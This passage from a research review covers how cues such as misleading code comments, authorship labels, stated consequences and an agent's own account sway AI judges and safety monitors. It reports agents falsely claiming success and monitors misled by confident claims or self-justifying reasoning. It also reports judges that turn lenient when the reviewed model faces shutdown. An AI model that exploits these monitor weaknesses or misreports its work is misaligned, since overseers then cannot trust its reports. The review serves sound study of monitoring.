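| | Task misdescribed | 68.8% | 76.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | None | 64.2% | 80.7% |
| | Declared correct | 82.8% | 65.3% |
| | Task misdescribed | 48.7% | 85.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | None | 49.0% | 83.5% |
| | Declared correct | 83.3% | 58.1% |
| | Task misdescribed | 24.5% | 93.0% |

GPT-4o accepted almost half of the wrong programs when a comment declared the code correct. It became much stricter when a comment misdescribed the task. Its acceptance of correct programs then fell most in Java, from 86.5% to 59.8%. It may have concluded that the program solved a different problem, or counted the inaccurate comment as a fault. Counting the comment as a fault would make sense in an ordinary code review, but not when the question is whether the program works.

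Neither comment much affected GPT-4o's ability to tell correct Python programs from wrong ones. The average of its two accuracy figures was 73.9% without a comment, 71.6% when the comment declared the code correct and 71.5% when it misdescribed the task. The comments mainly changed how often GPT-4o accepted programs. Llama was too strict without a comment, so the unsupported claim that the code was correct raised its average from 66.3% to 70.7%. A test that reported only overall accuracy would have missed most of GPT-4o's bias and made Llama's look like an improvement.

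The other cues had smaller effects. Comments presenting the author as a beginner made judges stricter in 95% of comparisons and changed accuracy by 5.6 percentage points on average. Comments presenting the author as an expert had a weaker and less consistent effect. Random variable names made judges more lenient in 80% of comparisons, although human readers would probably find such code harder to follow. Adding one unused function had no consistent effect, but adding eight reduced the share of wrong Python programs that Gemini 2.0 Flash rejected from 63.5% to 47%. This may be ordinary length bias, as Moon and colleagues acknowledge, because the extra functions made the programs several times longer.

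Larger models were no harder to mislead. Misdescribing the task changed GPT-4o's accuracy by 20.8 points on average, compared with 16.1 for GPT-4o-mini, and it changed Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy more than Llama 3.1 8B's. Having Gemini write test cases before its verdict did not help much. It reduced the accuracy lost on correct programs when the task was misdescribed from about 11 points to 3, but a declaration of correctness still raised acceptance by 8 points. Gemini's average accuracy without any cue also fell, from 71.6% to 66.8%.

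*Aletheia* (2026) found a similar effect in models of 7 to 32 billion parameters trained to verify code. Of the verdicts that changed when wrong code came with a statement that it was correct, 72% changed to the wrong answer. The figure was 71% when comments claimed an error in correct code. If a cue only added randomness, about half of the changes would go each way, and this was roughly the result (52%) when wrong code was labelled as the model's own.

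### Notes about one of two programs

Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, put the cues in the judge's prompt instead of the code. They used 5,352 pairs of good and bad answers to tasks in writing code, repairing code and writing tests. They added eleven kinds of note about the two answers, one at a time, such as a note that the first was a refined version of the second. They ran each pair once with the correct answer first and once with it second, to see whether a note made the judge more accurate or just more likely to pick the first answer.

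These are the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small model specialised in code, on the code-writing task. The last column is calculated from the other two:

| Description of the first candidate | Accuracy when the first is correct | Accuracy when the second is correct | Share of choices for the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No note | 61.0% | 44.3% | 58% |
| Refined version | 86.9% | 16.8% | 85% |
| Confident tone | 92.6% | 8.4% | 92% |
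| Long and detailed | 30.4% | 72.1% | 29% |

When the note described the first candidate's tone as confident, the judge chose that candidate about 92% of the time, whether it was correct or not. But this judge was hardly better than guessing without a note, so it had little other basis for choosing. Qwen3-4B was more accurate and less influenced by the notes. The "refined" note raised its accuracy by 9 points when the first candidate was correct and lowered it by 10 points when the second was correct.

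The study also gives results for an OpenAI model identified only as GPT, but these are hard to trust. For all eleven notes and all three tasks, the change in GPT's overall accuracy matches Qwen3-4B's to two decimal places. On the test-writing task, for example, a note about formatting and trivia lowered both models' accuracy by 16.50 points. Two different models would not produce 33 identical changes by chance. The table probably contains an error, so the GPT results can't count as evidence about a stronger judge, and the rest of the study should be read with some caution.

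### Authors, consequences and earlier checks

*Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about strong models. The researchers asked eight models whether pieces of code were safe or vulnerable. The main test used 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions and 435 benign counterparts. Further tests used 970 vulnerable pieces of Python code and 1,242 of Java.

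The researchers changed only the text around the code, and each change had a reassuring and an alarming version. The author was described as either experienced or new, the request stressed either the benefits of recognising safe code or the dangers of missing a flaw, and an earlier check had either cleared the code or not. The researchers also wrote a second wording for each change, but the second wording of the request altered the task itself.

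The table shows how many more functions four of the models flagged under the alarming version than under the reassuring one, in percentage points. It covers the C and C++ functions and the first wording. The first number in each cell is for vulnerable functions and the second for benign ones:

| Model | Author | Stated consequences | Earlier verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −4.4 / −5.8 | +21.5 / +21.7 | −9.3 / −10.9 |
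| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.7 / −1.6 | +13.6 / +18.7 | +28.1 / +32.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +3.8 / +3.4 | +19.9 / +20.6 | +4.3 / +5.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +17.6 / +18.4 | +35.0 / +36.8 | +40.9 / +44.6 |

Across all models, languages and wordings, 133 of the 144 differences in detection were statistically significant. Stated consequences shifted every model in the expected direction. They are part of the question's wording, whereas the author's identity and the earlier verdict are more like labels. Claude followed the earlier verdict strongly, while GPT-5.2 flagged fewer functions when told that an earlier analysis had found them vulnerable.

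The two numbers in each cell are close together, so the models gained about as many false alarms as correct detections. Only 49–55% of the functions they flagged were vulnerable, in a set where half were, so a flag gave a developer very little information. As with GPT-4o on the contest programs, the cue changed how readily the model gave one verdict but did not make it better at distinguishing the two kinds of code.

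The model's explanations support the same conclusion. GPT-5.2 flagged nine vulnerable functions only when told that a security expert had written them. It identified the real flaw in two of them and part of the flaw in two more. In the other five, it reported the wrong problem.

Claude's individual verdicts also changed more than the tiny average effect of the author cue suggests. Claude caught 12 flaws only when the author was described as a junior developer and 15 others only when the author was described as an expert. These changes almost cancel out in the average, like the document-specific biases in Popov's filenames, although some may be random variation.

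The cues had more effect on detection of flaws that require a reader to follow the program step by step than on detection of flaws with a recognisable pattern. The author cue changed detection by an average of 17.0 points for the first type and 8.6 points for the second. For earlier verdicts, the figures were 16.8 and 10.5. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) also found that framing lowered detection in controlled tests and that redacting the descriptions restored it.

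### One hundred flawed programs

Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, reached a more reassuring result. Thornton wrote 100 short programs in Python, JavaScript and Java, each with one known security flaw, and prepared up to eight versions of each that differed only in their comments. Eight models reviewed them in 9,366 primary evaluations. The main comparison is between programs without comments and the same programs with comments designed to suppress detection:

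| Model | Flaws found without comments | Flaws found with misleading comments | Detections lost | Detections gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 94.0% | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 91.9% | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 91.9% | 4 | 4 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0% | 93.0% | 1 | 5 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 96.1% | 92.0% | 5 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 71.0% | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.0% | 72.0% | 10 | 12 |
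| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53.0% | 58.0% | 12 | 17 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. More elaborate misleading comments, which Thornton tried on 30 of the programs, did no more harm.

The main comparison has at most 100 pairs per model, far fewer than the total of 9,366 suggests, and each model reviewed each version only once. The significance test uses only the programs where the result changed, to check whether lost detections outnumber gained ones by more than chance would explain. If a model missed five more flaws in 100 programs and gained none, the p-value would be 0.0625 (2 × 0.5⁵), which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Llama's result changed on 23 programs, so a significant decline would have required at least 17 losses, a net loss of 11 detections.

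The pooled results from all eight models are more informative. Across 773 pairs, the models lost 48 detections and gained 53, a net improvement of 0.6 percentage points. The standard error would be about 1.3 points (√101 ÷ 773) if the pairs were independent. It is somewhat larger because the models reviewed the same programs, but an average loss of 10 points or more is very unlikely.

The scoring method could still hide some harm from misleading comments, because it counted a response as a detection if it contained at least one keyword for the flaw. A misleading comment may name the flaw to deny it, so a model could receive credit for merely repeating the comment. Thornton argues that any scoring error cancels out because the keywords are the same in both conditions, but the model can repeat a comment only in the condition that has comments. In a small audit, one of 14 responses to the more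 elaborate comments was such a repetition (95% interval 0% to about 21%). The study also included no safe programs, so it can't show whether the comments changed the number of false alarms.

### Why the findings conflict

Newer models may explain part of the difference from the 2025 results. Farrag tested six current models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, on short Python and Java programs. When asked only for a verdict, they rejected 3.7% of correct programs and accepted 1.0% of faulty ones. GPT-4o's corresponding error rates on the Python contest programs were 15.3% and 36.9%. Farrag used different programs and added no misleading comments, but a comment is less likely to change the verdict of a judge that is rarely uncertain. Farrag also cites an experiment by Zhan and colleagues in which telling two judges that all tests had passed had no significant effect.

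But current models are less reliable on some code. In another study that Farrag cites, Mahmud found that twelve current models rejected between 2% and 59% of correct hardware designs.

Model age also can't explain why the two 2026 studies of security flaws disagree, because both tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3. Misleading comments did not lower the average detection rate of Thornton's three open models either, even though these models date from 2024, like most of the judges that were swayed on the contest programs.

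A more promising explanation is that the models had different tasks. Thornton's models had to find a specific flaw, and a comment that denies the flaw doesn't remove the evidence from the code. A judge of overall correctness has to decide that there is no fault anywhere, which is harder to establish and leaves more room for a reassuring comment to influence the verdict. *CodeCrash*, a study by Lam and colleagues that Thornton discusses, also fits this explanation. In that study, misleading comments and names lowered performance by an average of 23.2% on tasks that required models to reason about code rather than look for known types of flaw.

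The programs also differed. Thornton's were synthetic, typically 15 to 60 lines long, and automated scanning tools could detect every flaw. The commercial models found 89–96% of the flaws when the code had no comments. On the real C and C++ functions, models could hardly tell vulnerable code from benign code, so many verdicts were probably close enough for a small influence to change them. The same misleading comment fooled several of Thornton's models on only one program, which had a flaw in a multi-step authorisation process. This also suggests that misleading comments are more likely to hide subtle flaws. But difficulty isn't the whole explanation, since Thornton's open models missed 28–47% of the flaws in uncommented code and did no worse when comments were added.

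The apparent source of the information may also matter. A comment comes from the programmer whose work is under review. Shahriar and colleagues put the author's identity and the earlier verdict in the request, so the information appeared to come from the user, who is a more credible source than the programmer. This difference can't explain the results on the contest programs, where the comments were inside the code.

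Thornton suggests that models resist misleading comments partly because they can check them against the code. The evidence for this ability is mixed. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeFuse-CommitEval*, asked six open models whether programmers' descriptions of code changes matched the changes. The models caught 86% of the mismatched descriptions but recognised only 64% of the accurate ones, and were less accurate when the mismatch concerned the purpose of a change. These models were told to look for a mismatch, whereas a reviewer searching for security flaws may never compare the comments with the code.

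To separate these explanations, researchers would need to put the same comments into both simple synthetic programs and real code, then test the same models on two tasks: giving an overall verdict and finding a specific flaw. The results so far suggest that comments are a greater risk when a judge has to give an overall verdict on code that is difficult for it than when it is looking for a familiar flaw in a short program.

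## Does the way an action is presented change a monitor's verdict?

It can, and the largest effect in the published tests comes from where the action appears in the conversation. Several AI models rated their own actions as safer or more correct when judging them in the same conversation than in a new one. This matters because developers often use the same model to act and to judge its actions. For example, a developer may ask a coding agent whether a change it just made to a program is safe to accept.

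In a conversation with a language model, user turns contain what a person or program sends to the model, and assistant turns contain what the model writes. Code in an assistant turn therefore looks like the model's own work, even if no author is named.

### The same action in two places

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested ten models, mostly from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They compared three arrangements:

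- **Fresh conversation:** the action arrives in a user turn, and the model rates it.
- **Previous turn:** the action is in an earlier assistant turn, and the user then asks for a rating.
- **Same turn:** the model produces the action and rates it in a single reply.

In one task, the models wrote patches (proposed code changes) for real software problems and rated how correct each patch was. The researchers chose problems that a weaker model had failed to solve, to get enough faulty patches, and ran each project's tests to see which patches worked.

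They measured the ratings with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one:

AUROC = P(working patch rated higher) + ½ × P(equal ratings)

The monitor's AUROC (1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing) was 0.99 when the patch was in a fresh conversation, 0.92 when it was in the previous turn and 0.89 when it was in the same turn. The share of pairs ranked in the wrong order therefore rose from about 1% to 8% and 11%.

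The ratings of faulty patches rose more than those of working ones, so a higher threshold can't fully correct the bias. If every rating had risen by the same amount, AUROC would not have changed, and the developer could have fixed the problem by raising the threshold.

Khullar and colleagues also ran a security test in which they planted code comments, supposedly from the project's maintainers, asking for unsafe code. They kept only the patches in which the model had complied. In one setting, a monitor was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as the monitor's own.

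In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation, but 0 when the leak was presented as the model's own action. The opposite reversal was five to ten times less common. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason at greater length had no consistent effect on the bias. Every model showed the bias on some tasks but not others.

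### Why tests on fixed examples miss the effect

A model can be tested on-policy, where it judges what it has just produced, or off-policy, where it judges fixed material from elsewhere. Off-policy tests are convenient because a developer can collect examples and establish the right answers once, then reuse both for every monitor.

When Khullar and colleagues put patches from another source into the assistant turn, AUROC was 0.99 in both the previous-turn and same-turn arrangements. A developer who saw only those results would conclude that asking a follow-up question works as well as starting a new conversation, and might choose a blocking threshold that fails once the monitor judges patches it wrote itself.

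This comparison may have changed the monitor as well as the source of the patches, because the researchers describe it in one place as GPT-5 rating its own patches and Claude Sonnet 4 rating GPT-5's. A broader comparison, in which models rated other models' patches as well as their own, gives better evidence. The rise in ratings occurred mostly when a model rated its own patches.

On another task, an off-policy test would have got the direction of the bias wrong. Seven of the ten models rated fixed essays as more harmful when the conversation presented the essays as the model's own. Gemma 3 27B was harsher by 2.42 points out of 10, while Claude 3.5 Haiku was more lenient by 0.74. However, off-policy tests did detect the bias in 200 fixed computer-use scenarios, such as phishing emails and fake malware warnings.

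The researchers suggest that models recognise their own output in some way, but don't identify the mechanism. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found a related weakness, in which models corrected errors in outside text but missed the same errors in their own. Adding a word such as "But" or "However" after the error prompted some corrections, which suggests that the models could correct these errors but often didn't.

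### What a fresh conversation fixes

A developer can remedy this by copying the action and the relevant history into a new conversation and presenting them in a user turn. The monitor doesn't necessarily need to be a different model, since the AUROC of 0.99 in fresh conversations came from models judging their own patches. The main drawback is extra computation, because a new conversation has to process the material again, while a follow-up question can reuse the model's stored processing.

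A fresh conversation doesn't turn a weak reviewer into a good one. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 programs, documents and presentation scripts, and then planted five errors in each. The reviews got an F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real:

| Review | F1 |
|---|---|
| Fresh conversation | 28.6% |
| One review in the same conversation | 27.1% |
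| Second review in the same conversation | 21.7% |

The fresh review was clearly better than the second review in the same conversation, but its lead over a single review could be due to chance. It also found only 27% of the errors. Song's experiment may understate the benefit of a fresh review, because the errors were planted rather than made by Claude, and Khullar and colleagues' results suggest that the bias is weaker for such material.

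### Saying who wrote it

Khullar and colleagues also tested whether telling a model who wrote an insecure patch changed its rating of the patch. In fresh conversations, they told the model that it had written the patch, told it that another model had, or said nothing about the author. A model's average ratings typically differed by no more than 0.5 points on a ten-point scale across these versions. Placing the patch in the model's own turn had a much larger effect. Deleting "you wrote this" from a prompt will therefore do little to change the ratings if the patch stays in an assistant turn.

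The 0.5-point shift is close in size to the result in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, where the label "your own" raised scores by 0.43 points compared with "another language model". That scale ran from 1 to 7, so the difference was 7% of its range, while 0.5 points out of 10 is 5%. The two results seem to conflict because the 0.5-point shift looks small beside the effect of moving the patch into the model's own turn. The tasks may also matter, because a judge can check code for a vulnerability but has no such test for whether a set of story ingredients is original.

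### Consequences for the model under review

Developers can also influence a monitor by telling it what will happen after its verdict. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, collected 1,520 responses to prompts from three test sets. The responses included safe answers, subtly harmful or wrong answers, refusals, and openly harmful answers. Three judges classified each response as safe or unsafe under four sets of instructions, for a total of 18,240 judgments.

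One set of instructions mentioned no consequences. Two warned that models with consistently low scores would be retrained or permanently shut down, and the last stated that models with high scores would reach millions of users. The table shows how many of the subtly harmful responses the judges flagged as unsafe on HarmBench, a test set of harmful requests:

| Judge | No consequences | Retraining | Shutdown | Wide release |
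|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 33.1% | 26.0% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 31.3% |

All three judges became more lenient. The largest drop, 9.8 percentage points, came from the promise of wide release, which the researchers had expected to make judges stricter. The judges may have favoured the model under review, since a lenient verdict would help it avoid retraining or shutdown, or gain a wide release.

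The overall effect is smaller than these figures suggest. Gupta and colleagues report average drops of 2.2 to 3.5 points across all kinds of response in the two safety test sets, but their detailed results for those sets show average drops of only 0.3 to 2.6 points. On WildGuard, the second set, many of the changes were increases. Greater leniency can also reduce errors. The share of safe HarmBench responses that Qwen wrongly flagged fell from 10.0% to 7.3% when a consequence was stated.

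The experiment also didn't test an equally long but irrelevant addition to the instructions, so it can't show that the consequences themselves caused the change. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found that irrelevant information barely affected the performance of most safety judges, which makes the extra length a less likely cause. But that paper measured overall performance, which can stay the same even if a judge becomes more lenient.

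The cue in this experiment was in the judge's instructions, not in the artifact, so the developer who wrote it can delete it. The agent under review normally doesn't control those instructions, but it does write its own account of what it did.

### The agent's own account

Agents often finish a task by describing what they did, and the description may be false. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* cites a study of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up 23% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour.

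 The same paper (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI now check their own models for false claims of success.

An agent's false claim of success can mislead a monitor. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied simulated customer-service conversations in which an agent might announce a refund that did not appear in the database. Five judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged from the conversations whether the agent had completed the task. When they saw the full conversation, their AUROC for separating false claims of success from real successes was between 0.48 and 0.58, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

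The three judges that Advani examined more closely scored conversations 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completion, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the agent confidently claimed completion than when it admitted failure. An admission of failure is good evidence of failure, so some gap is reasonable when a judge can't see the database. But when Advani rewrote honest admissions as confident claims, about 20–25% of verdicts changed, which suggests that the wording itself had an effect.

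The judges still performed poorly when the final message was removed. Claude's AUROC rose from 0.58 to 0.64, the best result for any judge, while DeepSeek-R1's fell slightly. The judges also struggled to infer from the rest of the conversation whether the agent had succeeded.

A judge that sees only the final message can't detect a fault that leaves the message unchanged. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested this with a simulated support desk, where an agent could issue a correct refund but skip the required eligibility check. Each faulty run had a matching clean run, which gives a simple measure of detection:

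Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of matching clean runs flagged

Four types of fault didn't change the final reply. A 14-billion-parameter model that saw only the customer's request and the final reply flagged 34–76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching clean runs just as often (Δ = 0). When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 clean runs.

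The model's instructions affected its verdicts, as did the record it saw. When the model saw every step but had to judge only the reply, Δ was 0.69 instead of 1.00. Even the model that checked each step was poor at checking the agent's words against its actions, though it was good at checking the actions themselves. It flagged only 9 of 50 runs in which Mohammadi had added an unsupported promise to the reply.

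### Tying the verdict to recorded evidence

One response is to make the monitor cite evidence for its findings. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built a method that divides an agent's record into pieces, such as a paragraph of a message or a command with its result. The method keeps a reference to the source of each piece and groups the pieces by activity. It uses fixed rules for the grouping, so no language model writes a summary that could introduce new errors.

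The researchers tested eight models as monitors, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, on 100 real programming sessions. Each model had to find a decision that the user should check, and cite the evidence for it. All eight cited at least one correct piece of evidence more often with the grouped record than with the original. Claude Sonnet 5 improved the most, from 48% to 60% of sessions, but no model exceeded 61%. Models did worse on long records. With the original record, three of them averaged 67% on the shortest third of sessions and 42% on the longest.

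In one practical case that Sun and colleagues describe, an agent's checks of its connection to an online service had passed, but the monitor found that the checks had used only a stored response and reported that the live connection remained unverified. Evidence can therefore correct a reassuring result. However, Sun and colleagues did not vary the agent's account while keeping its actions the same, so their results don't show how well the method protects a monitor from a misleading account.

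A monitor can also gather new evidence. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes judges that open files or inspect the state of a system before reaching a verdict. Such a judge could check the database for the refund instead of relying on the agent's message.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes a monitor that approves or blocks a coding agent's actions. The monitor sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's messages, its descriptions of the commands or the commands' results. Anthropic wanted to prevent the agent from persuading the monitor to make a bad decision. It also found that including the agent's messages and the results lowered the monitor's performance on a test of actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Because the test removed both together, it doesn't show how much the agent's messages alone lowered performance.

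The complete system blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that it should have blocked. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor detected the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. Because the results are hidden from it, the monitor also can't check whether the agent found a job number in the system or invented it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, auto mode is now the default on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans.

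An agent's written reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Howe and Carroll (2025) found in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* that self-justifying reasoning made a small monitor miss breaches that it caught when it saw only the final answer.

### Filenames and titles in monitoring

There is almost no direct evidence on how filenames and titles affect monitors. None of these experiments changed only a filename or task title in an agent's record and compared the verdicts. In Popov's experiment, filenames affected marks for writing, and in Shahriar and colleagues' study, notes about authors and earlier checks affected verdicts on code, but neither had a monitor judge an agent's actions. Anthropic's monitor doesn't receive the agent's descriptions, but it still receives any filenames in the agent's commands.

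A direct test could have an agent run the same script under the names "clean_temp_files.py" and "wipe_customer_data.py". The monitor would need to see the script's contents, since otherwise the name might be its best evidence of what the script does. The test would also need both harmful and harmless scripts, to show whether a name makes the monitor less accurate or only more likely to raise an alarm. It should also include scripts that the monitor's own model has just written and named, because results from fixed examples may not apply to them.

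## Do judges say that a label influenced them?

They rarely do in the short rationales that most experiments collect, even when a label swap shows that the label changed the verdict.

People often check an AI judge by reading its rationale, so they can miss a label's influence if the rationale doesn't mention it. Suppose a judge fails an essay because its filename is "failed_draft.md", but writes that the argument lacks structure. The teacher sees a normal criticism and has no reason to suspect the filename. A mark with no rationale might have made the teacher more careful. According to *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), people in experiments were more likely to agree with a model's answer if they saw it before making their own judgment, even when the answer was demonstrably wrong.

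### The cue acknowledgment rate

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad and colleagues had six judges choose between two labelled texts and give a reason for each choice. They then calculated

cue acknowledgment rate = rationales that explicitly refer to the cue ÷ all rationales

Each rate covers 200 rationales, because the judges compared 100 pairs and then compared them again with the labels swapped. The table gives the rates in percent, first for the factual answers from ELI5 and then for the short stories:

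| Judge | Date | Human or AI | Education | Age | Ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 2.5 / 1.5 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 3.5 / 3 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 46 / 0 | 0.5 / 1.5 | 58 / 6.5 | 8 / 0 | 25 / 1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 57 / 5 | 2 / 0 | 76 / 13 | 0 / 0 | 46 / 4 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 3 / 1.5 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 7 / 5.5 | 7.5 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

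The judges almost never mentioned whether a story was labelled as written by a human or an AI, even though the label affected their verdicts. Swapping the labels shifted the verdicts of Qwen and Claude by 25 percentage points each, but none of their 400 rationales mentioned the supposed author. Gemma's verdicts shifted by 45 points, and three of its 200 rationales mentioned the author. No judge mentioned gender, but this is less worrying because gender labels hardly changed the verdicts.

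The rate covers all rationales, including many for verdicts that the label didn't change. A judge could in principle omit the label from those and still mention it whenever it changed the verdict. A rate of zero rules this out, and a low rate limits how many of the changed verdicts could have come with a mention of the label. Swapping the education labels changed Qwen's choice on at least 74 of the 100 story pairs, which account for 148 of its 200 rationales. Only 26 of the 200 mentioned education, so Qwen acknowledged the label in at most 18% of the cases where the label changed its choice.

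A mention doesn't prove that the label had an effect, either. Ethnicity came up in 46% of Qwen's rationales on ELI5 and 25% of Gemma's, but swapping the ethnicity labels shifted their verdicts by only 3 and 0 points. Acknowledging a label also doesn't remove its influence. The date came up in about half of each model's ELI5 rationales, and verdicts still shifted by 32 points for Qwen and 37 for Gemma.

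Marioriyad and colleagues don't explain how they detected acknowledgments, so we can't tell whether people read the rationales, a program searched for certain words or another model classified them. The method matters in borderline cases, such as a rationale that praises an answer as "more modern". Their definition of an acknowledgment also changed between the two studies. *The Silent Judge* counted a rationale only if it gave the cue as a reason for the verdict, and no rationale from either judge qualified. The later study counted any explicit reference to the cue, so a rationale that called the author's ethnicity irrelevant might have qualified.

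### What a brief rationale can reasonably include

The wording of the prompt may be part of the reason judges didn't mention the labels. The judges had to consider correctness and clarity and give "a brief explanation of why this response is better". A label doesn't make a response better, so a judge that follows this instruction literally should leave it out. A human marker given the same instruction would probably leave it out too.

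The prompt also required the choice before the reason, so these judges' rationales could justify their verdicts but could not have produced them.

Still, the request for brevity didn't stop judges from mentioning a label, since Qwen mentioned education in 76% of its ELI5 rationales under the same prompt. A fairer test of honesty would ask the judge to list everything that affected its choice. The zeros are therefore strong evidence that people can't rely on short rationales to find a label's influence, though only weak evidence that judges conceal it.

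### Longer records of reasoning

A judge that reasons before giving its verdict has more opportunity to mention a cue. Gupta and colleagues searched the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 32B for references to the consequences described in its instructions, such as retraining or shutdown. They report no matches in 4,560 judgments, although the judge had become more lenient.

That zero may be the result of a search that missed text it should have caught. The search terms included everyday words such as "production", "consequence" and "permanently", some of which should appear by chance in thousands of discussions of harmful requests. The detailed results also cover only about 3,460 of the 4,560 judgments.

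Newer judges sometimes leave clearer evidence. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files to check whether an AI agent had completed its task. Each judge assessed the work first without a cue, then again with a note in its instructions claiming that a domain expert had confidently reached the opposite verdict. False notes overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts.

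To find out why, the researchers gave three models the correct answer and the judge's records from both assessments. In 75% of the overturned verdicts by Claude Opus 4.7 and 67% of those by Claude Sonnet 4.6, the three models concluded that the judge had checked the work, reached the right verdict and then reversed it to match the note. In one example, a judge confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 rows of a database, then deferred to the expert and failed the agent. A careful reader of such a record can see that something went wrong.

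In the remaining cases, the judge invented evidence or an extra requirement, or stopped checking at the first sign that the note was right. These records can look like ordinary critical reviews, and a reader has to compare them with the assessment made without the note to see what changed. The percentages are approximate because AI models classified the cases, and one of those models was Opus 4.7 itself.

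The two Claude judges were somewhat more likely to be swayed by the note when they had taken more steps in their investigation (correlations of 0.21 and 0.23). Difficult cases may explain this, since they need more checking and leave more room for doubt. The two open models, Qwen3 235B and GPT-OSS 120B, were less likely to be swayed when they had taken more steps.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for influences that judges don't acknowledge. Its method uses a language model to suggest factors that might affect a decision, then flags those that significantly change the decisions but that the judge doesn't cite in its reasoning as a justification. In tests on seven models making decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions, the method found unmentioned biases related to Spanish fluency, English proficiency and formal writing,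 as well as known ones such as gender and race.

### Rationales that change when the verdict does not

A label might change a judge's reasons without changing its verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* tested this with five small judges of 7 to 9 billion parameters, which compared 1,000 pairs of summaries. In most of the tests, the same language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so a tie was usually the right verdict. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties.

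The judges saw the pairs without labels and with three kinds of label. The "true" labels attributed the first summary to a language model and the second to a traditional summarising program, although a language model had written both. The "flipped" labels were meant to swap these attributions, and the placebo labels were credible-looking badges that carried no information.

The researchers also compared three prompting protocols:

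- **Direct verdict:** the judge chooses a summary or a tie and explains its choice in two to four sentences.
- **Structured reasoning:** the judge considers accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before it decides.
- **Proof-before-preference:** the judge writes notes on each of those criteria, supported by quotations, and can't change them later. It then scores the summaries from the notes alone and adds up the scores to reach a verdict.

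With the direct protocol, the judges never called a tie. This is how often they chose the first summary in 1,000 comparisons:

| Judge | No labels | True labels | Flipped labels | Placebo labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral 7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr 7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

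Labels clearly changed the verdicts, but their meaning doesn't seem to be the main reason. Three of the five judges chose the first summary exactly as often after the labels were flipped, although a preference for work labelled as a language model's should have reversed their choices. Meaningless badges also affected most of the judges in a similar way to the labels.

The paper's measure of label anchoring can hide how large a shift is. It is

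label anchoring = L ÷ (L + O + T)

where L is the increase in the share of verdicts for the summary that the label favours, O is the increase for the other summary and T is the increase in ties, all compared with the blind condition. Decreases count as zero. With true labels and a direct verdict, Gemma's choices of the favoured summary rose from 540 to 1,000 and nothing else increased, so its label anchoring was 1.00. With proof-before-preference, Qwen's choices of the favoured summary rose only from 58 to 68 and its choices of the other from 57 to 60. This still gives 0.77 (0.010 ÷ 0.013), although the label moved just 1% of the verdicts.

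Structured reasoning did not stop labels from influencing the judges. Mistral's choices of the first summary rose from 206 to 920 when it saw the true labels. With the proof-before-preference protocol, the judges called 82–94% of the pairs ties, with or without labels. That was the right answer for these pairs, but a judge that called everything a tie would resist labels just as well. The experiment doesn't show whether the protocol would work when one summary is better and the labels favor the other.

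To study the rationales separately, the researchers kept only the pairs on which a judge gave the same verdict with and without labels. They converted both rationales into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) and calculated

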